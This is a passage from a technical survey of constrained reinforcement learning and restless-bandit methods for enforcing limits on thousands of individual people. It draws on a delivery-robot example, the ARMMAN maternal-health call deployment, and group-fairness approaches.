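This program has m·S₁·A₁ unknowns, which is 40,000 for 10,000 people with two conditions and two actions each. A program over joint conditions would have at least 2^10,000 unknowns. Each personal limit adds one constraint that involves only that person's four unknowns.

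Only the shared row prevents the service from planning for each person separately. *Optimizing Treatment Allocation to Maximize the Health of a Population* (2026) describes a method in which the planner attaches a penalty (a Lagrange multiplier) to each shared constraint, which splits the problem into one small problem per person. Once the penalty per visit is fixed, a person's own limit affects only their own problem. Tighter relaxations exist, but *Weakly-Coupled Multi-Action Restless Bandits* (2026) notes that they take more computation.

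The delivery robot does not fit this model because each action affects everyone on a corridor, so it can't choose a separate action for each resident. Residents may also affect each other, as when one person's crying baby wakes the neighbours. Factored models cover some of these cases by splitting the state into variables that each depend directly on only a few others. If a resident's next condition depends on the robot's corridor, their own condition and those of two neighbours, the learner has to estimate probabilities for only 5 × 2³ = 40 combinations per resident. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (2020) proves regret bounds that depend on the sizes of such groups of variables instead of the size of the joint state space. Even with fewer probabilities to estimate, finding the best policy over 2^m joint conditions can still be hard.

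### What the relaxation loses

The linear program limits the average number of visits, while a real service can't exceed its staff capacity on any day. Finding the exact optimum under a daily limit is PSPACE-hard, which is believed to be harder than NP-complete problems. *ID policy (with reassignment) is asymptotically optimal for heterogeneous weakly-coupled MDPs* (Zhang, Hong and Wang, 2025) instead starts from the linear program's solution, which gives each person an ideal policy. Every day, the planner goes through the people in a fixed order and carries out their ideal actions until the staff capacity runs out. Everyone after that point gets the action that needs no staff.

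Zhang, Hong and Wang prove that with m people, the average reward per person is within a constant times 1/√m of the optimum, even if no two people are alike, provided each person's condition settles into its long-run pattern fast enough under the ideal policy. Suppose each person needs a visit on a tenth of days, independently of everyone else, and the budget equals the average demand. With 100 people, demand averages 10 visits a day and typically varies by 3, so the service misses about 1.2 visits a day, or 12% of demand. With 10,000 people, demand averages 1,000 and varies by 30, so the service misses about 12 visits a day, or 1.2%.

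This small average loss falls on very few people. In the larger service, the first 9,000 people on the list almost never miss a visit. The last person misses about half of theirs, because on about half of all days the budget runs out before reaching them. The method reorders the list once at the start, so that every stretch of it uses a reasonable share of the budget. It then keeps the order fixed, because the proof depends on a growing set of people following their ideal policies without interruption. A method can therefore be close to optimal for the population and still permanently fail a few individuals.

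Wu, Zurek and colleagues add learning to this method. They use a simulator to estimate each person's transition probabilities and then plan as if the estimates were correct. For an error of ε, which can't be much smaller than 1/√m, their bound requires about m²/ε² samples for each person, condition and action. The total grows as m³ for a fixed error, and as m⁴ if the error must shrink to about 1/√m. For 10,000 people, m³ is a trillion, but both rates are polynomial rather than exponential.

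Part of this growth seems to come from the method. For identical people who meet some further conditions, Wu, Zurek and colleagues divide the population into blocks and give each block its share of the budget. The error then depends on block size instead of m. For a fixed error, their formula implies that the number of samples no longer has to grow with the population.

Neither paper covers personal limits. Both keep the number of shared constraints fixed as m grows and assume that every person has an action that uses no budget. A personal minimum would conflict with how the method uses that action, since it assigns "no visit" to people at the end of the list.

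### A guaranteed minimum for every person

Wang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *Online Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Long-Term Fairness Constraints*, give each person a guarantee of their own. At most B people can receive a visit at each step, and person i must receive one on at least a share η_i of steps in the long run. The learner knows neither the transition probabilities nor the rewards. The algorithm, Fair-UCRL, divides T steps into √T episodes of √T steps each:

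1. Estimate every person's transition probabilities and rewards, with confidence intervals.
2. Solve the relaxed linear program with optimistic rewards, choosing transition probabilities within the intervals. This is the extended linear program described earlier, with a small block of unknowns for each person.
3. For each person and condition, calculate how often the solution makes a visit when the person is in that condition. This share is the person's index.
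4. At every step of the episode, visit the B people whose current indices are highest.

Wang and colleagues prove that regret grows as √(S₁A₁mT), up to logarithmic factors. Each person's violation grows at the same rate, times a measure of how slowly that person's process settles. The violation is signed, so extra visits later can make up for missed ones.

As in the pricing methods, the factor of √m in the violation bound may come from the proof, which adds up everyone's estimation errors to bound one person's violation. If the proof used only that person's errors, √m would disappear from this term, leaving only logarithms. The √m in the regret bound is less of a concern because regret is a total over everyone. If the budget grows with the population, the loss per person shrinks.

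The ranking in step 4 is a more serious problem. Suppose ten people have only one condition each, the service makes three visits a day, and everyone must be visited on at least 5% of days. The linear program gives the seven people whose visits earn less reward exactly 5% each and divides the other 2.65 daily visits among the remaining three. Those three then have the highest indices, so the service visits them every day and the other seven never. The proof depends on the ranking policy meeting the limits, which it doesn't do here. When people's conditions change, their ranks change too, so others get visits, but the rule doesn't ensure that everyone gets enough.

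A variant, G-Fair-UCRL, avoids this by making all its required visits at the start of each episode. These visits can use up many of the available steps; in Wang and colleagues' largest simulation, they would take the first 96 of every 160.

That simulation has 300 people in three classes of 100, with six conditions each, a budget of 100, and minimum shares of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Over 25,600 steps, Fair-UCRL had lower regret than two earlier methods and G-Fair-UCRL. The plots show the shares of three people. All three ended up above their minimum, but one did so only after about 6,500 steps. One of the earlier methods kept falling below the minimum for two of them.

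The other tests are smaller, with 20 patients who use breathing machines for sleep apnoea, ten workers who label text and four satellite angles. In the patient test, the budget is five interventions per step and the minimum is a random number between 0.1 and 0.7. If each patient has a separate random minimum, the minimums add up to eight interventions per step on average, so a budget of five could almost never meet them all. Wang and colleagues report that the limits were satisfied, but they show results for only two of the 20 patients. None of the tests measures how violation changes with the number of people.

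### Other kinds of personal limit

*Restless Bandits with Individual Penalty Constraints* (Zamir and Hou, 2026) allows each person's limit to apply to any penalty, such as a device's energy use or the time since its last update. It also uses the fact that personal limits can be handled one person at a time once each visit carries a deduction from the reward. For a given deduction, a small linear program for one person finds the right weight on that person's own penalty. The person's index in a given condition is the largest deduction at which a visit is still worthwhile. The service visits the people with the highest indices.

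Each person's index depends only on their own process and limit, so existing indices don't have to be recalculated when someone joins or leaves, or when the budget changes. This is a large practical advantage over setting 10,000 Lagrange multipliers together.

Zamir and Hou prove that the policy is optimal and meets every limit when the system contains an unlimited number of copies of each person and the budget grows in proportion. They also assume that the policy settles into a single long-run pattern in which it never needs to randomise, which excludes cases like the ten people above. The theorem doesn't directly apply to ten thousand different people, because there is only one copy of each. In simulations that started from a few devices, violation was small with few copies and approached zero as copies were added. A rival method stayed within the limits in every setting of the first application,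 but earned less. Zamir and Hou also train neural networks to learn the indices. The networks worked well in tests with 40 and 60 devices, but Zamir and Hou give no bound on regret or on the amount of data needed.

| Result | How it avoids the joint state space | Constraints covered | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Yang and Vaswani (2025) | Known features | One | A number of samples that grows with d² |
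| Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) | Unknown features | One | Regret and signed violation of order K^(3/4) |
| Zhang, Hong and Wang (2025) | Separate known processes | A fixed number of shared budgets | Loss per person of order 1/√m |
| Wu, Zurek and colleagues (2026) | Separate unknown processes | A fixed number of shared budgets | Loss of the same order, after a number of samples that grows as m⁴ |
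| Wang and colleagues (2023) | Separate unknown processes | One shared budget and one minimum per person | Regret and signed violation of order √(mT), if the ranking policy meets the limits |
| Zamir and Hou (2026) | Separate processes | One shared budget and one limit per person | Optimality with unlimited copies of each person |

### Health calls to thousands of mothers

Restless bandits are already used with thousands of people, though without guarantees for each person. ARMMAN, a non-profit in India, sends automated health messages to pregnant women and new mothers, many of whom stop listening. Health workers can call only a few of them each week. Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions and Deployment*, describe SAHELI, a restless-bandit system that chooses whom to call. It has been in use since April 2022 and has served more than 350,000 mothers.

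Each mother has two states, engaged or not engaged, depending on whether she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds that week. The system ranks mothers by the Whittle index, which measures how much a call now is worth in future engagement. Each mother's process has only four unknown probabilities, but there is too little data to learn them separately for each person, so a neural network predicts them from details such as age, education and income. Because this pools data across mothers, one who differs from others with similar details may get the wrong priority.

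*Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) reports the first trial, which included 23,003 mothers over seven weeks. The system chose about 225 of them a week for a call, which reduced the total loss of engagement by 32% compared with making no such calls. Calling mothers in turn reduced it by 5%, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the two methods was also uncertain (p = 0.098). In a later trial with three groups of 3,000, the original method reduced losses by 10%, and a version that trained the network directly for better calling decisions reduced them by 31%.

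The only constraint in this model is the weekly number of calls, so a mother may never receive one. In the later trial, each treated group received 300 calls a week, enough to call each mother once every ten weeks. Guaranteeing every mother a call that often would use all the calls and reduce the slack to zero. The system could still choose when to call each mother, but not whom to call more often. Guaranteeing one call every twenty weeks would leave half the calls for the mothers who would benefit most.

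## Computing a policy under thousands of constraints

A guaranteed minimum for every mother would add thousands of rows to the linear program that plans the calls. Even with all the necessary data, a designer would still have to solve that program. When the limits apply to expected costs, 10,000 rows are manageable, and computing time often depends more on the size of the environment than on the number of people. Limits that must hold in every run are much harder to plan for.

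### The size of the linear program

With 10,000 residents, the robot's linear program has 1,000 unknowns and 10,200 rows. Even if every resident has a different cost for every combination of trip, state and corridor, the residents' rows contain 10 million numbers, or about 80 megabytes. An interior-point solver, a standard kind, typically needs a few dozen iterations. Each iteration takes about 10,200 × 1,000², or 10 billion, arithmetic operations, which is around a second on an ordinary computer, so the robot could plan its day in about a minute.

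The work per iteration grows in proportion to the number of rows, but with the square of the number of unknowns. The extended linear program, which also searches over possible models, has 20,000 unknowns. Solving it could take several hours before every episode, rather than a minute, unless the solver can exploit the many zeros in the program. Efroni and colleagues expect even the smaller program to need too much computation to be practical when there are very many states.

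The pricing methods described earlier replace the linear program with many rounds of simpler computation. In each round, the planner multiplies each resident's costs by that resident's price and adds up the results, which takes about 10 million multiplications for 10,000 residents. Backward induction then takes only about S²AH = 20,000 more. Working out every resident's expected cost takes another 10 million. Nearly all of this computation is spent on the residents' costs, but one iteration of the solver still takes about 500 times as much computation as a full round.

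The number of rounds can cancel this advantage. With ε = 0.1 and a slack of 1, the bound for multiplicative price updates is about 9 million rounds, which would take hundreds of times more work than solving the linear program. The number actually needed may be much lower, but for a building this small the linear program is the safer choice. Prices are more useful in large environments. With a million states, the linear program would have 50 million unknowns, while the work of backward induction grows only in proportion to the number of possible transitions.

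### Adding people's limits only when a policy breaks them

The planner can also leave most rows out of the linear program until it needs them. This method, constraint generation, works as follows:

1. Solve the program with only a few residents' limits, or none.
2. Compute every resident's expected cost under the resulting policy.
3. If nobody is over their limit, stop.
4. Otherwise, add the limit of the resident who is furthest over, and return to step 1.

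In the example where the first corridor earns the most, the planner first sends all ten trips there. It then adds the limit for one resident of that corridor and solves again, which leaves three trips there and might move the other seven to the second corridor. After it adds the limits for one resident of the second corridor and one of the third, the trips are split 3, 3, 3 and 1, and nobody is over the limit. The planner has solved the program four times and used three of the 10,000 personal rows.

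The resulting policy is exactly optimal. Leaving out limits can't lower the best achievable reward, so a policy that is best under some of the limits and also satisfies the rest is best under all of them. Every resident's limit is still enforced, because step 2 checks all of them each time. In the worst case the planner adds every resident's limit and solves the program 10,001 times, but when few limits bind it usually adds far fewer.

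### Infinitely many constraints

*Semi-Infinitely Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2023) applies constraint generation to problems with a constraint for every point in a continuous region. For example, a ship may have to keep its pollution below a limit at every place on a map. In the robot's building, each point could be a list of p features of a possible resident, such as where they live and how lightly they sleep. The theory requires costs and limits to change gradually with these features.

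Their first algorithm, SI-CRL, estimates the transition probabilities from a fixed dataset and builds the same kind of extended linear program as HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues. It starts with the constraint for a single point and repeatedly adds the most violated constraint until no violation exceeds a set tolerance. To find that constraint, it can try random points. If the costs are concave in the features and the limits are convex, it can instead follow the gradient towards the worst point.

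With data from a simulator, about

S²A² / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

samples are enough for relaxed feasibility, ignoring logarithms. That is a billion for the robot with 1/(1 − γ) = 10 and ε = 0.1. The bound contains neither the number of constraints nor p, because the costs are known and the only uncertainty is about the transitions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the constraints do not make the problem statistically harder. This extends the earlier argument about known costs to infinitely many constraints.

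The bound on computation is far worse. If the region is one unit wide, the number of times the algorithm has to solve the linear program is at most on the order of

(S²A / ((1 − γ)ε))^p.

For the robot, this bound is 200,000 with one feature and 40 billion with two. In the proof, every new constraint is clearly violated, while constraints close to earlier ones are nearly satisfied, so the chosen points stay a minimum distance apart. The bound is the number of such points that fit in the region. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that in theory this is no better than checking a fixed grid, and suspect that the bound is loose. For an actual list of 10,000 residents, the simpler limit of 10,001 solves applies however many features they have.

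Their second algorithm, SI-CPO, handles environments too large for a linear program and uses no Lagrange multipliers. In each iteration, it estimates the current policy's costs and looks for the most violated constraint. If the violation is within the tolerance, it changes the policy slightly to increase reward. Otherwise, it changes the policy to reduce the cost in that constraint. At the end, it randomly picks one of the policies whose violation was within the tolerance.

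With high probability, every policy that passed comes close to satisfying every limit, apart from an error that depends on how well the chosen type of policy fits the problem. A manager could therefore draw one of these policies and keep it permanently. The algorithm needs about 1/(ε²(1 − γ)⁶) iterations, regardless of the number of constraints. But a random search for the worst constraint must try about (1/((1 − γ)ε))^p points per iteration, which for the robot is 10,000 with two features and a million with three.

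### Sewage and ships

Zhang and colleagues compared both algorithms with a baseline that places a fixed grid over the region and treats each grid point as an ordinary constraint. In the first test, an operator switches between sewage outfalls in a square region. Each switch has a cost, and the pollution at every place in the square must stay below a limit. When SI-CRL and the grid each used nine points, the grid's policy violated the limits between grid points much more severely than SI-CRL's policy did.

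SI-CRL also took less time to reach a given accuracy, although it solved many linear programs and the grid method solved only one. The solver can continue from its previous solution after a row is added, and SI-CRL needed far fewer rows. SI-CPO, which tried 100 new random points in each iteration, converged in fewer iterations than grids of 250, 500 and 1,000 points.

In the second test, a ship had to reach its destination without polluting any place too much, with stricter limits near a protected site. Zhang and colleagues used a version of SI-CPO with neural networks, which found an efficient route within the limits. The method with a grid of 1,000 points found no permissible route. Larger grids did not help, and their results kept fluctuating during training.

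| Seconds per iteration | SI-CPO | 250 grid points | 500 grid points | 1,000 grid points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sewage | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Ship | 11.4 | 8.9 | 10.1 | 11.8 |

In the sewage test, each extra constraint added about 0.3 milliseconds per iteration. If that rate held, an iteration with 10,000 constraints would take about three seconds. In the ship test, training the networks took most of the time, so quadrupling the number of constraints increased the time by only a third.

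SI-CPO would lose part of its advantage in the robot's building, because a grid can miss violations between its points, and a list of residents has nothing between its entries to miss. Pollution also spreads smoothly, so a few well-chosen places can represent their surroundings, but a resident with a rare illness may resemble nobody else. A check of 100 random residents out of 10,000 would miss that person 99% of the time.

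### Neural networks with a cost for each person

Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks when there are too many states to list. One network chooses the actions, and others, called critics, predict the total future reward and the total future amount of each cost. With 10,000 residents, the designer would need 10,000 cost critics, or one network with 10,000 outputs.

The algorithm also has to combine everyone's limits into one policy update. For each cost, it computes a gradient, the direction in which changing the policy network's parameters raises that cost fastest. *LOCU* (Lim and Yoo, 2026) explains how common ways of combining these gradients can fail. If the algorithm adds all the weighted costs into a single penalty, the corrections for two residents with opposing needs can cancel, even when both are over their limits. If it corrects for one resident after another, the result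 depends on the order. When many gradients are almost parallel, small errors in them can cause large errors in the update.

Lim and Yoo's method keeps each change to the policy within a small region around the current one. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Compute a gradient for the reward and for every cost, adjusted for how strongly each parameter affects the policy's behaviour.
2. Set aside every constraint with so much room that no change within the region could break it.
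3. Group nearly parallel gradients, and choose one from each group to describe the possible changes.
4. Replace the chosen gradients with perpendicular directions, treating them all symmetrically so that their order does not matter.
5. Find the best change in these few directions, while still enforcing every constraint that remains after step 2.

If some limits are already broken, the last step instead looks for a change that reduces all the broken ones without breaking others.

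They tested this on a simulated two-legged robot that walks to a goal under six constraints on balance, height, foot timing, speed, contact with hazards and energy. They added two looser versions of each constraint, for a total of 18. The reward stayed about the same, and the final policy satisfied every limit. In the first fifth of training, 9.5 constraints remained after screening and the method needed 5.7 directions, on average. By the last fifth, these averages had fallen to 4.9 and 2.8.

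The test shows that the method works well with redundant constraints. But any policy that meets a limit also meets looser versions of it, so the test is weak evidence of how the method would perform with constraints for 18 people with different needs.

Each update also takes a lot of computation even when the active set is small, because the algorithm must compute every gradient before it can determine which constraints to set aside. Adjusting each gradient takes ten iterations, each with at least one backward pass through the policy network. With 10,000 residents, every policy update therefore takes at least 100,000 backward passes, plus about 50 million comparisons between pairs of gradients.

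When there are few constraints, parallel hardware keeps this growth from adding much training time. In one set of tasks, total training time rose from 10 minutes 19 seconds with six constraints to 10 minutes 44 seconds with 15. At the same rate per constraint, 10,000 constraints would add nearly eight hours, and the real increase would probably be larger because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of constraints.

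### One forecast for everybody

Critics for different residents duplicate much of their work, since each must learn where the robot will go. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) separates this shared part from the costs. One network describes each state and action by d learned features. A second network predicts each feature's discounted future total, which plays the same role as an occupancy measure. Each cost is a list of d weights, and its predicted future total is the weighted sum of the predicted feature totals.

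With this design, a new resident adds d weights instead of a new critic. If someone's sensitivity changes, the designer can fit new weights to observed costs without retraining the networks on how the robot moves. For any given Lagrange multipliers, the designer can combine everyone's weights into one set of d weights, so choosing an action takes no longer with 10,000 residents than with one.

Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler's experiments have a single cost, the number of steps an agent spends on marked squares, which must not exceed five. The agent has to cross one, two or three rooms. By the end of training, their agent reached the goal safely in more than 60% of attempts with two rooms and more than 30% with three. Rival methods did much worse with two or three rooms, but they used default settings, while Girstl and colleagues had tuned their own method. With one room, the best rivals succeeded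 in over 80% of attempts, against about 70% for Girstl and colleagues' agent. When the marked area changed shape, their agent found new safe paths after refitting only the reward and cost weights.

The method works only if the features capture whatever makes an action harmful. If the features leave out the motor's pitch, for example, no choice of weights can describe a resident bothered only by high sounds. The predicted totals also depend on the policy, so the shared network needs more training after a large change in behaviour. Girstl and colleagues report that methods of this kind tend to struggle when observations are complex.

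### Doing without predictions of future cost

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way to fine-tune language models, needs no critic. It samples several outputs or courses of action from the same starting point. It scores each one by subtracting the group's average total reward from its own and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the best samples get positive scores and the worst get negative ones.

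*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) extends this to constraints by standardising each cost separately before applying its multiplier. If the reward and the weighted costs were combined into one number before standardising, all the terms would share a standard deviation that depends on every multiplier, so raising one resident's multiplier would also change how strongly the others count. The multipliers and the weight on the reward always add up to one, much like the shared budget described earlier.

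In a driving test, the target was 99% compliance with each of three constraints: avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area and driving in the right direction. On real scenes, compliance with the drivable-area constraint was 78.9% before this training, 88.7% with the simpler method and 92.8% with separate standardising. With separate standardising, compliance was 95.7% for avoiding collisions and 98.9% for driving in the right direction, so the policy missed all three targets, the last one narrowly. The other tests, a grid world and school mathematics problems, had two and three constraints respectively.

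For 10,000 people, standardising each cost would take little computing time, but it works poorly for rare harms. If a resident suffers harm in one sample out of 1,000, only about 1% of groups of ten samples will include that harm, and in the rest the resident's cost doesn't influence the policy. Standardising gives a harm a score of 3 if it occurs in one of the ten samples, but 1 if it occurs in five. The Lagrange multipliers therefore no longer measure the trade-off in the original units.

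Girgis and colleagues store a separate Lagrange multiplier for each constraint. A designer could instead train a network to output a resident's multiplier from features such as their corridor and how lightly they sleep. The network could give a newcomer a sensible multiplier at once and learn from similar residents. It would save little memory, since even 10,000 multipliers take up almost none. Like pooled estimates, it could also set an unusual resident's multiplier too low.

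The experiments in this section used at most 1,000 constraints, in Zhang and colleagues' grids, where neighbouring points have almost the same limit. Wang and colleagues' test of guaranteed visits is a closer comparison for constraints on separate people, but its 300 simulated people belonged to only three classes. The tests with neural networks used far fewer constraints, apart from the ship test. They give little direct evidence about thousands of people with different needs.

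### When every run must respect every limit

All these methods rely on limits that apply to expected costs and on policies that may randomise. Suppose a robot has to take each delivery down one of two corridors, with one resident in each. Some deliveries are louder than others, and each resident's limit is half the total noise. If the limits apply to expected noise, the robot can toss a coin for each delivery. If they must hold in every run, it has to divide the deliveries into two sets with exactly equal total noise, which is the NP-complete partition problem. A computer can try all 1,024 ways of dividing ten deliveries, but 100 deliveries can be divided in about 10³⁰ ways, which is too many to try.

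McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study limits that a running total must stay within at every moment of every run. They prove that finding the best policy is NP-complete even with one limit, one state and two actions. With two or more limits, it is NP-hard even to find a policy that satisfies them all. They conclude that an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of limits is unlikely to exist.

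Their exact method adds everyone's running total to the state and forbids any action that could take a total over its limit, which turns the problem into one without constraints. In the robot's building, each of the five corridors has a total of 0, 1, 2 or 3, so there are at most 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, or 20,480 when combined with the robot's 20 states. Adding residents doesn't change that number, because everyone on a corridor has the same total. But if each pass of the robot wakes only some of the residents on a corridor, each resident needs a separate total, and 20 residents have about a trillion combinations.

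To save time, the planner can round the totals and allow each limit to be exceeded by a small amount. McMahan and Zhu prove that this approach can match the best achievable reward in polynomial time if the largest possible cost is not too large. But rounding reduces only the number of values each total can take, so 20 separate totals with ten values each still have 10²⁰ combinations.

Randomising has no advantage under these limits. McMahan and Zhu show how to turn any randomised policy into a deterministic one that stays within the same limits and earns at least as much reward. But the best achievable reward can drop abruptly when a limit is lowered slightly. For example, lowering a resident's limit from 3 disturbances to 2.99 rules out a whole trip.

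Banning randomness makes planning NP-hard when the limits are on expected costs, as explained earlier. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) proves that polynomial-time algorithms can still find approximately optimal deterministic policies, which had been an open question for nearly 25 years. The approximation also covers limits that must hold in every run. However, McMahan and Zhu's result shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can meet two or more such limits exactly unless every NP problem can be solved in polynomial time.

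Even limits on expected costs can make a policy hard to compute if they apply from a particular moment. A resident who comes home at noon may want a limit on the disturbance expected from then on, whatever happened in the morning. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies such limits, which apply to the expected future cost from individual states. It considers policies that always use the same action probabilities in a given state. Finding a nearly optimal one is NP-hard, even if it may exceed every limit by a small fixed amount.

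The proof translates a logical formula into a decision problem in which each variable has its own state with a limit on it. The number of limits grows with the formula, so the proof does not rule out fast methods for problems with only a few limits. When thousands of residents each want a limit that applies from the moment they come home, no method can be fast in every case unless every NP problem can be solved quickly.

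## Fewer constraints than people: grouping and sampling

A designer can impose fewer limits than there are people by grouping people and limiting each group's average cost. The designer can also draw some people at random, impose only their limits, and rely on the resulting policy to meet most other people's limits too. Either method can reduce 10,000 constraints to a few hundred or a few thousand. How much protection a person loses depends on how closely they resemble the rest of their group or the people sampled.

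### What a group limit promises each member

A group constraint requires the average expected cost of g people to be at most α:

(C_1(π) + … + C_g(π)) / g ≤ α.

If no cost can be negative, the constraint guarantees each member only that their own expected cost is at most g·α, since one member may bear the group's entire cost. It also limits the share of members whose expected cost is t or more to at most α/t, since a larger share would push the average above α. If some actions benefit people, so that costs can be negative, even these weak guarantees fail, because one member's benefit can offset another's harm.

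Suppose 10,000 people live in the robot's building, 2,000 on each corridor. Each trip disturbs everyone on one corridor, so ten trips a day cause 20,000 disturbances, an average of 2 per resident, whichever corridors the robot uses. A limit of 3 on the building-wide average therefore has no effect. If trips down the first corridor earn the most reward, the robot will make all ten there and disturb each of the 2,000 people who live there ten times a day. A limit of 3 per person would have allowed only three of those trips.

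Smaller groups don't solve this by themselves. The designer could form 2,000 groups of five, each with one resident from every corridor. Each group would then have ten disturbances a day in total under every policy, so its average would always be exactly 2 and the 2,000 constraints would protect nobody. Grouping residents by corridor needs only five constraints and loses no protection. But a designer who wants to report that every group is within its limit, without giving up any reward, has a reason to prefer the mixed groups.

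A designer who wants the group limit to guarantee a personal limit of b, but doesn't know how members' costs are related, must set α = b/g. For 2,000 people and a personal limit of 3, α is an average of 0.0015 disturbances a day. If a corridor's residents formed one such group, this limit would nearly close the corridor.

### Group fairness in reinforcement learning

Research on fairness in reinforcement learning mostly concerns groups, and often compares them instead of setting a limit for each one. In *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (2019), demographic parity means that a majority and a minority receive the same cumulative reward on average. A bank, for example, would have to lend to both groups equally often. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (2024) uses a version that allows a small difference.

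When decisions affect people's later circumstances, equal treatment now can still produce unequal results. *Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes* (Chi, Shen and colleagues, 2021) splits the gap between two groups' long-run rewards into differences in what the groups earn in the same state, in the policies they face, and in how often they reach each state. Its method trains a shared policy that makes the groups' state frequencies more alike. Groups with equal total rewards can still be treated unequally at particular steps, so *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* (2022) applies parity at every step. In experiments with non-Hispanic white and Black individuals, its method produced smaller gaps than rival methods at the same level of reward. *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) adds penalties for unequal group rewards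 to a widely used policy-learning algorithm.

Groups can have equal averages even when some of their members are severely harmed. Suppose the building has two floors of 5,000 residents, each spread evenly over the five corridors. If the robot makes all ten daily trips down the first corridor, both floors average two disturbances per resident, so parity between floors holds, but 1,000 people on each floor hear the robot ten times a day. Parity can also require harm that helps nobody. If the robot had to pass the first corridor's residents once a day to leave its charging point, parity between corridors would require it to disturb everyone else once a day too, even if it had a route that disturbed nobody else.

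*Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) instead sets a minimum reward for every group. When this minimum is as high as possible, every group does at least as well as it would under a policy that gives all groups equal reward.

They also deal with people who belong to several groups. *Average Individual Fairness* (Kearns, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2019) gives the example of an imaginary society divided equally into men and women and into blue and green people. A classifier that wrongly jails all blue men and green women, and nobody else, has equal error rates for both sexes and both colours, yet the equal rates do not protect blue men. Protecting every combination of features as well would address this, but Eaton and colleagues count 2^d such groups for d features, or about a million for 20.

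Eaton and colleagues' algorithm doesn't need to list every group. In each round, a learner finds the best policy for the current weights on the groups' rewards. A regulator then solves a separate optimisation problem to find a group that is doing badly, and puts weight on that group's reward. Their bound on the number of rounds is the larger of two terms. The first grows with the sixth power of the number of states and doesn't depend on the number of groups, while the second grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. Groups here are sets of states, so 20 states allow at most about a million groups. Even with all of them, the first term is tens of millions of times larger than the second, so the number of groups doesn't affect the bound.

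Protecting each person individually is still demanding. To give each of 10,000 people their own minimum, the designer would have to represent each person by at least one state. S would then be at least 10,000, and S⁶ would be at least 10²⁴.

In the experiment, an agent moved around a small network whose nodes were divided into three groups by number of links. Each step earned 0.1 in the first group, 0.2 in the second and 0.3 in the third. Without constraints, the agent went to one of the nodes with the highest reward and stayed there. When each group had to earn an average of at least 0.04 per step, a simpler version of the algorithm met all three minimums within a few rounds. If we ignore travel between nodes, the agent must spend 40% of its steps in the first group and 20% in the second, which lowers its average reward from 0.3 to 0.2. The three groups did not overlap, so the experiment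 doesn't test protection for intersections of groups. The simpler version also has no polynomial bound on its running time.

Group constraints can equalize the average burden across groups, a use that personal limits can't replace. With a personal limit of 3, the robot's best policy disturbs the first corridor's residents three times a day and everyone else 1.75 times on average. If the first corridor houses a minority that is already worse off, the designer may object to this difference even though nobody is over their limit. Keeping the personal limits and adding one constraint, that the minority's average must equal everyone else's, brings both averages to two disturbances a day and lowers the reward from 6.5 to 6.

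### When grouping costs nothing

Corridor groups work because their members have identical costs. People with similar costs can also share a limit, at a price that the designer can calculate. Suppose the costs of residents i and j differ by at most η in every state and for every action. Their expected totals under a policy with occupancy measure q then differ by

|C_i(π) − C_j(π)| = |Σ q(h, s, a) · (c_i(h, s, a) − c_j(h, s, a))| ≤ η · Σ q(h, s, a) = Hη.

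The last step holds because the robot makes H trips a day, so the q's add up to H. If everyone in a group is this similar, no member's expected cost exceeds the group's average by more than Hη. Limiting the average to b − Hη therefore keeps every member's expected cost at or below b. For the robot, H is 10, so keeping the difference to 0.1 disturbances a day requires the members' costs to agree to within η = 0.01 per trip.

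The number of groups needed is called the covering number, which is the smallest number of representative cost functions such that everyone's cost function is within a given distance of at least one of them. We can then replace each person's constraint with that of a nearby representative.

Suppose each resident hears some fixed share of the trips through their own corridor and nothing else. With fifty representatives per corridor, at shares of 0.01, 0.03 and so on up to 0.99, every resident's share is within 0.01 of a representative's. That makes 250 groups across the building's five corridors, whether it has 10,000 residents or ten million. If residents also hear a varying share of the trips through one neighbouring corridor, the same grid has 5 × 50 × 50 = 12,500 cells, which is more than the number of people in the 10,000-resident building. If each of the 100 state-action pairs can disturb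 each person differently, the grid has 50¹⁰⁰ cells. The number of groups never has to exceed the number of people, but with this much variety it may come close.

The relevant covering number is that of the residents' own cost functions, whereas a grid covers every possible cost function. If most residents are alike, a few groups cover most of them, and a resident with a rare condition forms a group of one. Grouping by similarity therefore keeps a separate limit for that resident, who needs it most.

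The bound Hη can also be much larger than the actual difference. For example, two residents' costs may differ by 0.5 in a state that the robot reaches at most once in 20 days. That state then adds at most 0.025 a day to the difference between their totals, although Hη is 5. If the transition probabilities are known, the planner can find the largest possible difference exactly by solving two ordinary planning problems, one with reward c_i − c_j and the other with reward c_j − c_i.

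A designer can protect every member of a group fully, with no extra risk for anyone, by using one constraint that takes the highest cost to any member for each state and action, and the strictest limit of any member. If this tightens the limits by 0.1, the building's best reward falls by only 0.05, because the optimal Lagrange multipliers add up to ½.

The savings may also be small. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues' bound grows with the logarithm of the number of constraints, so constraining 250 groups instead of 10,000 people reduces the data requirement by only 17%.

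### Choosing groups before the costs are known

To group people by cost, a designer has to know each person's cost, which may be too difficult to collect. In practice, designers group people by visible features such as corridor, floor or age. This works if these features explain most of the differences in cost.

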